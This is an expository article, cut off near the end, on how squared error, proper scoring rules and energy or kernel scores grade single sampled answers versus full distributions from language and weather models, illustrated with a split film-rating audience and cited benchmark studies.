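# Scoring sampled outputs: squared error, proper scoring rules and generative models

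## What is being scored when a model's answer is a random draw?

Forecast verification is the part of statistics that grades predictions against what later happened. Some of its methods compare one predicted number with one outcome. The best known is squared error, the square of the difference between the two. Other methods, called scoring rules, grade a whole probability distribution. The forecaster says how likely each outcome is, and the rule computes a score from that forecast and the actual outcome. Generative models don't fit neatly into either group, because they have a distribution over possible answers but often give the user only one, drawn at random. This applies to language models and to weather models that researchers run many times from slightly different starting points.

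A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The whole response is therefore random too. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, base a testing method on this. A tester fixes the prompt and the settings, runs the request many times with no memory of earlier runs, and counts the answers. Each answer is a draw from the model distribution for that prompt, written P, and the counts estimate P. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so it works on commercial systems, though Garcia-Lorite and Merino note that an outsider cannot check whether separate runs are independent.

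A setting called temperature controls how random a model's answer is. Above zero, the model samples each token. At zero, it always takes the most likely token, according to *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing model outputs. The result is then a point answer, a single fixed answer like a mean, a median or a most likely value.

The outcomes have a spread as well. People give the same film different ratings, and no single rating is correct. The true distribution of outcomes for a given prompt is called the target distribution, written Q. Suppose that half of the people rating a film from 0 to 10 answer 2 and the other half answer 8. The mean is 5, although nobody answers 5. Every rating is 3 away from the mean, so the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 9.

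We can compare three models of these people. The faithful sampler has a model distribution equal to the target, so it answers 2 half the time and 8 half the time. The hedger always answers 5 and the committed model always answers 2, so each has a distribution with all the probability on one number. The best model depends on the use. The hedger is enough for someone who wants the average rating, but simulating an audience requires the faithful sampler, even though it will sometimes answer 8 when the next person's rating is 2.

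### What a benchmark takes from the model

A benchmark can score one draw, several draws, an average of draws, or the probabilities, and this choice determines which of the three models it can distinguish.

| What the benchmark takes | Faithful sampler | Hedger | Committed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 2 or 8, by chance | 5 | 2 |
| A hundred draws, kept separate | about fifty 2s and fifty 8s | 5 every time | 2 every time |
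| The average of a hundred draws | close to 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The probabilities | half on 2, half on 8 | all on 5 | all on 2 |

A single answer of 2 could come from the sampler or from the committed model. The more answers we average, the harder it is to tell the sampler from the hedger.

Standard testing software often scores only one draw. *Scoring & Metrics*, the scoring guide for the widely used benchmark-running program lm-evaluation-harness, gives an example with 64 runs per question, but by default the program scores only the first. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, instead averages the scores from all runs by default, according to its *Scoring Metrics*. Averaging scores is different from averaging answers. If the sampler answers 2, 8, 8 and 2, averaging the four scores gives a steadier estimate of how well a single draw does, while averaging the four answers gives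 5, which the sampler never answered.

Some methods average the answers on purpose. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) proposes combining many sampled responses into a final answer that suits the metric. For squared error, the best answer is the mean of the model's distribution, according to the summary of the method in *RELISH* (2026). With this procedure, a faithful sampler's final answer is 5, so from the outside it looks like a hedger.

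Other benchmarks keep the draws separate. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) covers 40 well-known statistical distributions, gives the model each task 100 times, and compares the spread of the answers with a reference. Probabilities are harder to pin down than the table suggests, because there is more than one way to get them. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tests three ways of getting a model's estimate of how a social group answers survey questions: reading the model's token probabilities for the answer options, asking for thirty sampled answers in one response, and asking the model to write out the percentages. It measures the distance to the real survey results by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). GPT-4 scored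 0.550 by token probabilities, 0.278 by the thirty sampled answers and 0.229 by written percentages. Spreading the probability evenly over the options would have scored 0.363, so by the first method GPT-4 did worse than a model with no knowledge of the group. These are 2024 models, but the problem is general, because written percentages are text about a distribution and can differ considerably from the distribution that produces the model's answers.

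### Scores for point answers and scores for distributions

A scoring function, such as squared error, (x − y)², compares a point answer x with an outcome y. Scoring functions dominate in practice. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, counted 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that summarised forecast performance by an average error, and 58 of them used squared error. He objects that people ask for "a forecast" without saying which feature of the distribution they want, then grade it with whatever error measure is convenient. In his simulation, a statistician who knows exactly how a volatile asset price behaves forecasts its true mean each day, while a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error favours the median and the statistician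 reported the mean. The statistician does much better under squared error, which favours the mean. Gneiting concludes that the forecaster must know the scoring function in advance or know which quantity to report.

A random draw satisfies neither condition. It is one member of the distribution, not a value chosen to summarize it. A benchmark that applies squared error to the draw still treats it as a point answer.

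People have worried since at least 1950 that a score can distort what forecasters report. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that a weather forecaster may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would score than to analyse the weather. Brier proposed asking for probabilities and scoring them so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If rain falls on three occasions out of ten, and the forecaster cannot tell those occasions from the rest, the best forecast under Brier's score is a 0.3 chance of rain every time, rather than a flat "no rain".

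The general condition behind this is propriety. Write S(P, y) for the score of the forecast P when the outcome is y, with lower scores better. One outcome proves little: if the next person happens to answer 2, the committed model looks perfect. So the definition uses the expected score, the average over outcomes from the target distribution:

S(P, Q) = E[S(P, Y)], where Y is a draw from Q.

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution:

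S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q.

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, so that the true distribution is the sole winner.

The word "strictly" matters, because a rule that gives every forecast a zero is proper but useless. A rule that grades a distribution by the squared error of its mean is also proper, but it scores the sampler and the hedger equally, since both have a mean of 5. Squared error on a single draw is not even proper, because the hedger's expected error is lower than the faithful sampler's.

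Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a report that became a standard journal article in 2007, developed the theory for outcomes of almost any kind. They showed that proper scoring rules correspond to convex functions on the space of distributions, so there are infinitely many such rules. They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better and the inequality is reversed. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent work treats lower scores as better. They also caution that, although a proper rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

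### Hedged answers, cautious words and stated probabilities

"Hedging" has several meanings in this literature. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) sets out the forecasters' sense, in which a forecaster hedges by issuing a probability other than the one they believe. Under a proper score, a forecaster gains nothing by hedging. Hedging in this sense can also move a forecast away from the middle. If the score is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), a forecaster who believes in a 30% chance of rain does best by announcing 0.

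A hedged answer is, more narrowly, a point answer placed between the possible outcomes to keep expected error low, even if that value seldom or never occurs, and the constant 5 is a pure example.

Linguists use "hedge" for cautious wording such as "probably" or "I think", which weakens the speaker's commitment to an answer without changing the answer, so "probably 2" is still 2. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how much confidence such phrases convey, and the English speakers gave ranges that averaged about 23 percentage points in width. When they compared models' cautious wording with other signs of confidence on multiple-choice questions, token probabilities matched the models' accuracy best and stated numerical confidence matched it worst. Their study was about a model's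 confidence that its own answer is correct, while Meister and colleagues' was about how opinion divides in a population. A model could be good at one without being good at the other, which may explain why the two studies' findings look opposite.

A stated probability, such as "Half of them will say 2 and half will say 8", is a forecast of the distribution, and a proper scoring rule can grade it directly. On yes-or-no questions, a stated 0.5 is easily mistaken for a middle answer, like a rating of 5 in this example. But 0.5 is the correct probability if the event happens half the time, whereas nobody gives a rating of 5.

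### Whether a metric rewards hedging and whether models hedge

A metric rewards hedging if a hedged answer gets a better expected score than a faithful draw. This follows from the metric's arithmetic, so it can be true even if no model has ever hedged. Checking whether models do hedge means looking for answers of 5 where some people say 2 and others say 8.

There is good evidence that models favour particular options instead. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose among five options so that the first and the last each came up half the time. In 200 separate calls it chose the first option every time, almost exactly as the committed model would. This is not a clean test for hedging, because the instruction gave the middle options zero probability, but other experiments show a similar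 preference for particular options. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports on models from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. When asked to pick evenly among left, right, up, down and fire, models favoured "up", but after the experimenters reordered the list, they favoured "left" and "right".

Jang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o could describe target distributions that it could not sample from. This is unsurprising when the prompt states the target, since the model can copy the numbers, but their survey experiment is more persuasive. Pooled answers from 100 simulated respondents had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real results, and asking the model directly for the distribution reduced this to 0.22. Much of the narrowing of sampled answers seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo-2, an open model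 family with a public training record, the distance from the target distributions rose at every stage of this training, from 0.236 to 0.442, and none of those stages used squared error to grade answers.

Metrics also differ in what they reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten influential evaluations and found only one that gives even minimal credit for indicating uncertainty. Marking answers only as right or wrong favours guessing, and an exact-match test on the ratings would never give the hedger a point.

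Scoring a finished model with a metric affects which model looks best but doesn't change the model. The metric's incentive affects behaviour only if developers act on it, for example by training on the metric, choosing between models by it, or processing the draws to suit it, as regression-aware inference does. Even training directly on a scoring rule's incentive does not fully determine how a model forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to state probabilities for real events under five different proper scoring rules. In theory all five make the honest probability the best report, yet the resulting models differed in calibration and in how they used the probability scale.

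A low squared error also doesn't show that a model hedges. If the prompt contains enough information about each person, the model might predict who will answer 2 and who will answer 8, and its error would be low even if it never answered 5. An evaluator has to look at the model's answers to distinguish the two cases.

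## Why does squared error favour the average answer, and when is that right?

Squared error prefers the hedger to the faithful sampler because of a short piece of algebra. Let Y be an outcome from the target distribution Q, let m be the mean of Q, and let a be any fixed answer. The error splits into two parts:

Y − a = (Y − m) + (m − a).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (Y − m)², (m − a)² and a cross term, 2(Y − m)(m − a). The cross term averages zero, because outcomes above the mean balance outcomes below it. What remains is

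E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Q) + (a − m)².

Lindgren's lecture notes, *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (2026), derive this in the same way, by splitting the expected squared error into two terms. The first is the spread of the outcomes, which doesn't depend on the answer. The second is the squared distance from the answer to the mean, so the best fixed answer is the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution.

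For the film audience that splits evenly between 2 and 8, the mean is 5 and the variance is 9. The hedger answers 5, so its average squared error equals the variance, 9. The committed model answers 2, which is right for half the audience and 6 points off for the other half, so its average squared error is the average of 0 and 36, or 18. That equals the variance of 9 plus the squared distance between 2 and the mean, which is also 9.

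Now let the answer be a draw X from the model distribution P, independent of the outcome once the prompt is fixed. For each value that X might take, the expected error is Var(Q) + (X − m)². Averaging over X, by the same algebra as before, gives

E[(Y − X)²] = Var(Q) + Var(P) + (mean of P − mean of Q)².

When a model answers with a random draw, its expected squared error includes the variance of its own answers as well as the variance of the outcomes. A faithful sampler has the same mean and variance as the target, so its expected squared error is exactly twice the variance, which is 18 here. This ties with the committed model and is worse than every fixed answer strictly between 2 and 8. Even a constant answer of 2.1 has a lower expected error, 17.41.

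Any mixture of 2s and 8s ties with the committed model, because each answer has an average squared error of 18 for this audience. A model that answers 8 once in a hundred times therefore gets the same expected score as one that has the proportions right. A model that picks 4 or 6 at random has an average squared error of only 10, although nobody in the audience gives either rating. A model with the right mean can always improve its squared error by becoming more under-dispersed (varying less than the outcomes do).

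The doubling is well known in image restoration, where software reconstructs a picture from a noisy or shrunken copy that many originals could have produced. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that a random draw from the possible originals, weighted by their probability, has exactly twice the lowest achievable squared error. Its root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, is therefore about 1.41 times the minimum. They also compared 16 image-enlarging programs and found a gap of nearly this size between those with the most natural-looking output and those with the lowest error.

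A faithful sampler has exactly twice the lowest possible squared error, but producing realistic outputs requires at most that much error. Blau and Michaeli require the outputs as a whole to have the same distribution as natural images, which is a weaker condition than matching the spread of possible originals for each copy. In one of their examples, the signal has variance 1. When the noise also has variance 1, halving each noisy value gives the lowest possible error, 0.5, while drawing from the possible originals gives an error of 1. Multiplying each noisy value by 0.71 instead gives outputs with the same overall distribution as the signals, with an error of only 0.59. This method still gives one fixed answer per input, so it can't simulate the range of possible originals for a single input. In compression, the error can reach the twofold limit. *On Perceptual Lossy Compression* (2021) proves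 that, at a fixed file size, perfect realism exactly doubles the lowest achievable squared error.

### Averaging several draws

Averaging removes the sampler's extra cost gradually. The mean of K independent draws varies K times less than a single draw, so for a faithful sampler the expected squared error of that mean is

Var(Q) × (1 + 1/K).

In the film example, the error is 18 for one draw, 13.5 for two, 9.9 for ten and 9.09 for a hundred. Most of the gain comes from the first ten draws, which bring the error within 10% of the hedger's. The formula assumes that the draws are independent. If a model lists thirty numbers in one response, they may influence each other, and their average could then vary more or less than the formula implies.

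Weather forecasters call a set of draws an ensemble, and they use the same relation to check whether its spread is right. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), on a machine-learning weather model, explains that in an ideal ensemble of K members, the real weather is indistinguishable from another member. The squared error of the ensemble mean should then equal the variance among the members times (K + 1)/K. *GenCast* (2023), on another such model, uses the same correction and treats too little spread as a sign of an under-dispersed ensemble, provided that the forecasts have little bias. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) points out that the correction is needed because the mean of a few members is itself uncertain.

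A benchmark that averages different numbers of draws for different models is therefore unfair. In *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (2026), the root-mean-square error of one model's average fell 11%, from 2.680 kelvins with two draws to 2.388 with twenty. The error of a faithful sampler would have fallen 16%, so this model probably had some bias, too little spread, or both.

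### Correlation across many prompts

Many benchmarks report a correlation across prompts, and the sampler scores lower on this measure too. Suppose a test covers many films and the ratings have total variance V. Differences between films explain a share r of this variance, so the films' mean ratings have variance rV, and ratings of the same film have an average variance of (1 − r)V.

Correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. If a model always answers with the film's mean rating, its answers have a covariance of rV with the individual ratings and a standard deviation of √(rV). The ratings have a standard deviation of √V, so the correlation is

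rV / (√(rV) × √V) = √r.

A faithful sampler's answer is related to the next viewer's rating only through the film, so their covariance is still rV. But the sampler's answers have the same variance as the ratings, V, so the correlation is rV/V = r.

With V = 12 and r = 1/4, the films' means have variance 3 and each film's audience has variance 9, as before. The model that answers with means gets a correlation of 0.5 and the sampler gets 0.25, although both have the same information about the films. A model that answered with cruder means, capturing only a sixteenth of the total variance, would also get 0.25. Averaging the sampler's draws helps here too, raising its correlation to 0.38 with four draws and 0.47 with twenty.

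Squared error penalises the sampler even more. In this test, the mean squared error is 9 for the film means, 18 for the sampler, and 12 for a model that ignores the title and gives the overall average for every film. In general, a faithful sampler has an error of 2(1 − r)V and the overall average has an error of V, where V is the total variance and r is the share the prompt explains. The sampler therefore does worse whenever the prompt explains less than half of the variance. This also affects R², which compares a model's squared error with that of the overall average. The sampler's R² is 2r − 1, or −0.5 in this case, so a perfect model of the audience can have a negative R², which people usually read as proof that a model has learned nothing useful.

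### Medians, most likely answers and right-or-wrong grading

Other metrics favour other answers. Suppose 70% of the audience now answers 2 and 30% answers 8. The mean is 3.8, the variance is 7.56, and 2 is both the median and the most likely answer.

| Answer | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean, 3.8 | 7.56 | 2.52 | 0% |
| The median and most likely answer, 2 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 70% |
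| A draw from a faithful sampler | 15.12 | 2.52 | 58% |

The sampler matches the outcome 58% of the time because both are 2 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 and both are 8 with probability 0.3 × 0.3. It can't come alone in first place under any metric that compares one answer with one outcome. The expected score of a random answer is an average of the expected scores of the fixed answers it might turn out to be, and an average can't beat the best of them. The size of the penalty varies, though. With the even split, the sampler and every fixed answer from 2 to 8 have an expected absolute error of 3, so hedging has no advantage.

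Absolute percentage error favours low answers because it divides the size of the error by the outcome, which heavily penalises overestimates of small outcomes. In the even split between 2 and 8, a constant answer of 2 has an average percentage error of 37.5% and a constant 8 has one of 150%, although the two answers are equally good by any symmetrical measure. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price, the statistician who forecasts the true mean has an average error of about 258,000 times the outcome, because some outcomes are close to zero. Someone who forecasts a ten-billionth every day has an average error of 1.00 times the outcome. Even so, between 44% and 52% of respondents used this metric in three business surveys from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting cites.

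Exact match needs some tolerance when outcomes are continuous, since a prediction of 3.8 will almost never equal the outcome exactly. The best answer is then the middle of the interval of the permitted width that contains the most probability, so the best answer depends on the tolerance. Gneiting gives an example from medical statistics, where researchers proposed counting a predicted survival time as accurate if it was within a factor of two of the truth.

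Blau and Michaeli show that the mean and the most likely answer can go wrong in different ways. They made pictures out of a hundred small tiles, each a handwritten digit or, about one time in eleven, a blank. They added noise and reconstructed the pictures in two ways. The mean of the possible originals was blurry because it averaged different digits together. The most likely original was sharp, but more of its tiles were blank as the noise increased. All blanks are identical, so their probability is concentrated on a single image, while every handwritten digit is slightly different and has only a tiny probability.

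Most tests of factual knowledge use a version of exact match, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves that such grading favours guessing. Abstaining always scores zero, but at least one answer must have some chance of being right, so guessing that answer has a higher expected score.

The same arithmetic gives the most likely rating its 70%, but ratings vary because people disagree, whereas a person's birthday has one correct value and the spread reflects the model's uncertainty. In both cases, the best-scoring reply is the most likely answer with no sign of doubt. Squared error would pull the same model towards the average, so "benchmarks reward hedging" and "benchmarks punish hedging" can both be true, of different benchmarks and different kinds of hedging.

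The incentive can change how models rank. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it attempts nearly every question, but it gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

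One remedy is to subtract L points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. Someone who is 70% sure expects 0.4 points from answering under the first penalty but −0.2 under the second, and so should abstain there. Exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric.

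Kalai and colleagues tested this with four leading models of late 2025 and a simple safeguard against false answers. The model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On the ordinary questions, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every model's score, and GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30. It also helped slightly when the prompt stated that there was no penalty, but this is weaker evidence because in that case the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is limited because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a real question.

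### When the mean is the right target

Squared error is still a proper score, though not a strictly proper one, when the evaluator applies it to the mean of the model's distribution rather than to a draw. Lindgren describes it as a proper score that targets the expectation.

Gneiting proved a general version. If some quantity computed from the forecaster's distribution, such as its mean or median, is always a best answer under a scoring function, then scoring that quantity against the outcome gives a proper scoring rule. Evaluators can therefore fix a single-draw test by scoring the mean of the model's distribution instead of one draw. They can compute the mean exactly if they can read the model's probability for each rating, and otherwise they can estimate it from many draws. In the evenly split audience, this cuts the sampler's expected squared error from 18 to 9, the same as the hedger's.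 Telling the two apart requires a score for the whole distribution, such as the energy score.

Many scoring functions have the mean as their best answer. According to Gneiting, the statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, apart from constant multiples, squared error is the only one of these functions that depends solely on the difference between answer and outcome.

For yes-or-no events, the mean determines the entire distribution. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the mean is the probability of rain. Squared error on a stated probability is therefore strictly proper, and it is the Brier score up to a constant factor. Squared error on a sampled yes or no is not strictly proper. With a 30% chance of rain, stating 0.3 has an expected error of 0.21, always answering "no" has 0.30, and answering "yes" at random 30% of the time has 0.42. The forecaster who samples has the right probability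 but the highest expected error of the three, because they submit a random answer instead of the probability itself.

Gneiting's advice, which would prevent this kind of mismatch, is either to announce the scoring function beforehand or to name the quantity wanted and use a scoring function that suits it. In the asset-price simulation, a statistician told in advance that absolute error will be used reports the median instead of the mean, which lowers the average error from 0.97 to 0.86 with no new knowledge of the asset. Open rubrics apply this first option to factual questions. The second option would replace "predict this person's rating" with "give the mean rating of people like this one", and a language model's developer would then know to average the draws.

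The advice also implies that one answer can't always be the best for several metrics. Before the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates by root-mean-square error and average percentage error, among other measures. Gneiting calls minimising both an impossible task, since the two have different best answers. When a competition uses several such metrics, he would let entrants submit a separate forecast for each. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) similarly warns that an unsuitable scoring function can lead to "grossly misguided conclusions" about forecast quality.

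Which quantity to ask for depends on the decision, and *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) assigns that choice to the decision maker, not the forecaster. The mean is the natural choice when outcomes add up. Suppose 70% of a museum's visitors donate $2 and 30% donate $8. A thousand visitors will give about $3,800, so the museum can budget with the mean even though no visitor gives $3.80. If it used the most common donation instead, it would budget for only $2,000. The mean also makes sense when large errors are disproportionately harmful and a middling answer is safe. Blau and Michaeli mention medical imaging as a field where accuracy may matter more than a natural look. A sharp but invented detail in a scan could do more harm than a blur.

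The mean is much less useful when outcomes near it don't really occur. Huang (2026) makes this point in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* about models that learn by predicting hidden parts of an image. If several completions are plausible, the prediction with the lowest squared error can fall between them, where typical data don't lie. The same problem affects some questions about the film audience. If a studio wants to know what share of people will give the film at least 7, it would conclude from the hedger's answers that nobody will, and from the sampler's that half will, which is correct.

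A single draw is the wrong thing to submit when someone wants a best estimate. A forecaster who has the whole distribution and submits one random value from it discards most of that information, and squared error rightly penalises this. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the squared error of 18 as a measure of how well the model understands the audience. The 18 still matters if a product shows each user one sampled number and users treat it as an estimate. It is then the error they actually get, and the developer could halve it by showing the mean.

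## What do scores for whole distributions measure instead?

Strictly proper scoring rules can distinguish the faithful sampler from the hedger, while scoring the mean can't. The best known are the logarithmic score, the Brier score and the energy score. For single numbers, the energy score becomes the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For the evenly split film audience, the sampler gets the best expected score under each rule. The values below assume that the evaluator knows the model's distribution exactly, because estimating it from a few draws creates other problems.

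### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score depends on one number, the probability P(y) that the model gave to the outcome y:

S(P, y) = −log P(y).

The sampler gives probability 0.5 to whichever rating the next viewer chooses, so with natural logarithms it always scores 0.69. The hedger gives zero probability to both 2 and 8, so its score is always infinite, because minus the logarithm of zero is infinite. The committed model gets a perfect 0 when the viewer answers 2 and an infinite score when the viewer answers 8, so its expected score is infinite too.

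If a language model's token probabilities are available, the evaluator can multiply them to get the probability of a whole answer. The answer's logarithmic score is then the sum of its tokens' logarithmic scores. Sampled answers alone don't supply this probability.

Gneiting and Raftery show that rewarding a model by P(y) itself, without the logarithm, is improper. They call this the linear score. In the audience where 70% answer 2 and 30% answer 8, a model that reports those probabilities scores 0.58 on average, while one that puts all its probability on 2 scores 0.7. These are the exact-match rates of the sampler and the committed answer, because P(y) is the chance that a single draw matches the outcome. The logarithm removes the incentive to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic score, where lower is better, reporting 70% and 30% has an expected score of 0.61, and reporting 90% and 10% has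 an expected score of 0.76.

For continuous outcomes, a probability density replaces P(y), which forecasters can sometimes exploit. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting challenge in which entrants submitted densities for quantities that took only certain values. The logarithmic score rewarded them for placing very tall spikes on those values. With ratings from 0 to 10, an evaluator can avoid this problem by scoring the probabilities of the eleven possible answers.

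### The Brier score

The Brier score uses the probability of every option, including those that didn't occur:

S(P, y) = Σ (P(i) − 1{i = y})²,

where the sum runs over all ratings i, and 1{i = y} is one for the rating that occurred and zero for the others. The sampler is off by 0.5 on the rating that occurred and by 0.5 on the other one, which gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The hedger scores 2, because it gives probability 0 to the rating that occurred and probability 1 to a rating that didn't. The committed model scores 0 or 2 depending on the viewer, an average of 1.

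The Brier score is a squared error, but it doesn't favour the hedger, because it codes each viewer's answer as a row of eleven digits, with a one in the place of the chosen rating and zeros elsewhere. As in the rain example, the mean in each place is a probability. The mean of these rows is therefore the entire target distribution, with 0.5 in the place for 2, 0.5 in the place for 8 and zeros everywhere else. The mean still minimises expected squared error, but only one distribution has this mean, whereas countless distributions of ratings have a mean of 5.

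As with rain, this works only if the evaluator scores the probabilities rather than a sample drawn from them. If the evaluator codes one sampled answer in the same way, the sampler's expected score doubles from 0.5 to 1, the same as the committed model's.

### CRPS and the energy score

CRPS compares the model with the outcome at every possible threshold. For each number x, it takes the model's probability F(x) that the rating is at most x, and compares this with one if the actual rating y is at most x and with zero if it isn't. It adds up the squared differences over all thresholds:

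S(P, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Between 2 and 8, the sampler's F(x) is 0.5. The squared difference there is 0.25 whichever way the viewer answers, and the range is 6 wide, so the score is 1.5. The hedger's squared difference is 1 over half of the range (from 2 to 5 for one viewer, from 5 to 8 for the other), so it scores 3. The committed model scores 0 for half of the audience and 6 for the other half, so it also averages 3.

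An equivalent formula uses draws instead of thresholds:

S(P, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the model. This is the energy score for a single number. For several numbers at once, such as one viewer's ratings of two films, the energy score uses the straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers, though it is not very sensitive to how those numbers depend on each other.

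The first term measures how far the outputs are from the outcome on average, and the second is a credit for spread. For the sampler, the average distance to the outcome is 3. Two of its draws are also 3 apart on average, since they are equal half the time and differ by 6 otherwise, and the credit is half of that, 1.5. The hedger and the committed model also have an average distance of 3, but their outputs never vary, so they get no credit.

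A model can't gain by spreading its answers too widely. Suppose it answers 5 − s or 5 + s with equal probability, so that it is the hedger when s is 0 and the faithful sampler when s is 3. As s grows from 0 to 3, the average distance to the outcome stays at 3, because each answer moves towards one half of the audience and away from the other. The credit is s/2, so the score improves from 3 to 1.5. Beyond 3, each extra point of s adds a full point to the average distance but only half a point to the credit, so the score worsens, reaching 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 for a model that answers 0 or 10.

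The factor of one half is essential. Without any credit, the score would be the absolute error of a draw, and the hedger would tie with the sampler. With a full credit, every value of s from 3 upwards would score 0, so the score would not penalize extra spread.

For a model that always gives the same answer, CRPS equals the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this lets us compare point and probability forecasts directly, in the units of the outcome.

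### What happens when the exponent changes

The general energy score raises both distances to a power β:

S(P, y) = E|X − y|^β − ½ E|X − X′|^β.

It is strictly proper for any β above 0 and below 2, as long as the average distances are finite. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on pretrained models that make predictions from tables of data, includes this version among its scores.

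At β = 2, the strictness disappears. The average squared distance from a draw to the outcome is the model's variance plus the squared error of its mean. The average squared distance between two draws is twice the variance, so the credit equals the variance. The two variances cancel:

S(P, y) = (mean of P − y)².

The sampler scores 18 − 9 = 9, and the hedger scores 9 − 0 = 9. The subtracted term exactly cancels the variance that the sampler's random draws add to its expected squared error. This makes the score proper, but the score depends on the forecast only through its mean.

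In this example, the hedger's score is 2^(2 − β) times the sampler's. The ratio is 2 at β = 1, about 1.41 at β = 1.5 and 1 at β = 2. The score is not proper when β is above 2. At β = 3, for example, the hedger scores 27 and the sampler 54.

At the other extreme, as β approaches 0, every non-zero distance counts as 1. For ratings, the energy score then becomes half the Brier score. The exponent therefore controls how much the score distinguishes between close and distant wrong answers.

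### Kernel scores

The Brier and energy scores both belong to a larger family called kernel scores. A kernel k(x, x′) is a measure of how similar two outcomes are, and its score is

S(P, y) = ½ E k(X, X′) + ½ k(y, y) − E k(X, y).

The first term penalises draws that resemble each other, the middle term doesn't depend on the model, and the last term rewards draws that resemble the outcome. A kernel equal to 2 for identical ratings and 0 for different ones gives the Brier score. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2024) gives the kernel for the energy score and notes that the logarithmic score is not a kernel score.

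Outcomes needn't be ordinary numbers. For wind direction, Gneiting and Raftery use the angle between two directions, so 359 degrees and 1 degree are 2 degrees apart. The measure of similarity, k, must be positive definite, which means that for any outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, and any weights a₁, a₂ and so on, the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative.

This condition lets us represent each outcome as a point in some space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, where k is the inner product (the generalised dot product) of two points. A distribution then has a mean in that space. Allen and colleagues explain that a kernel score is half the squared distance between the model's mean and the point for the outcome. The score is therefore still a squared error of a mean, and it is strictly proper when no two distributions have the same mean in that space. The row of eleven digits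 behind the Brier score is one such representation. The energy score with exponent 2 leaves the ratings on their original line, where many distributions share a mean, so it is not strictly proper.

A strictly proper kernel can still be a poor choice for a particular test. In the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ(x − x′)²), γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With γ = 1, ratings of 2, 5 and 8 count as almost completely dissimilar, and the hedger's score is four times the sampler's (1.00 against 0.25). With γ = 0.01, all three ratings count as similar, and the scores are 0.086 and 0.076. The sampler still scores better, as it must under a strictly proper kernel, but a benchmark would need far more data to detect the difference. Choosing a suitable measure of similarity is even harder for written answers.

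Mixing forecasts can also improve kernel scores. Allen and colleagues prove that a weighted mixture of several forecasts never has a worse kernel score than the weighted average of their separate scores. Suppose one model always answers 2 and another always answers 8. Each has an expected CRPS of 3, but choosing between them at random reproduces the faithful sampler, which scores 1.5. Averaging their answers would instead give 5 every time, as the hedger does, and leave the score at 3.

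### Entropy and divergence

Even a perfect model of the film audience doesn't score zero. Any proper score's expected value splits into two parts:

S(P, Q) = H(Q) + d(P, Q).

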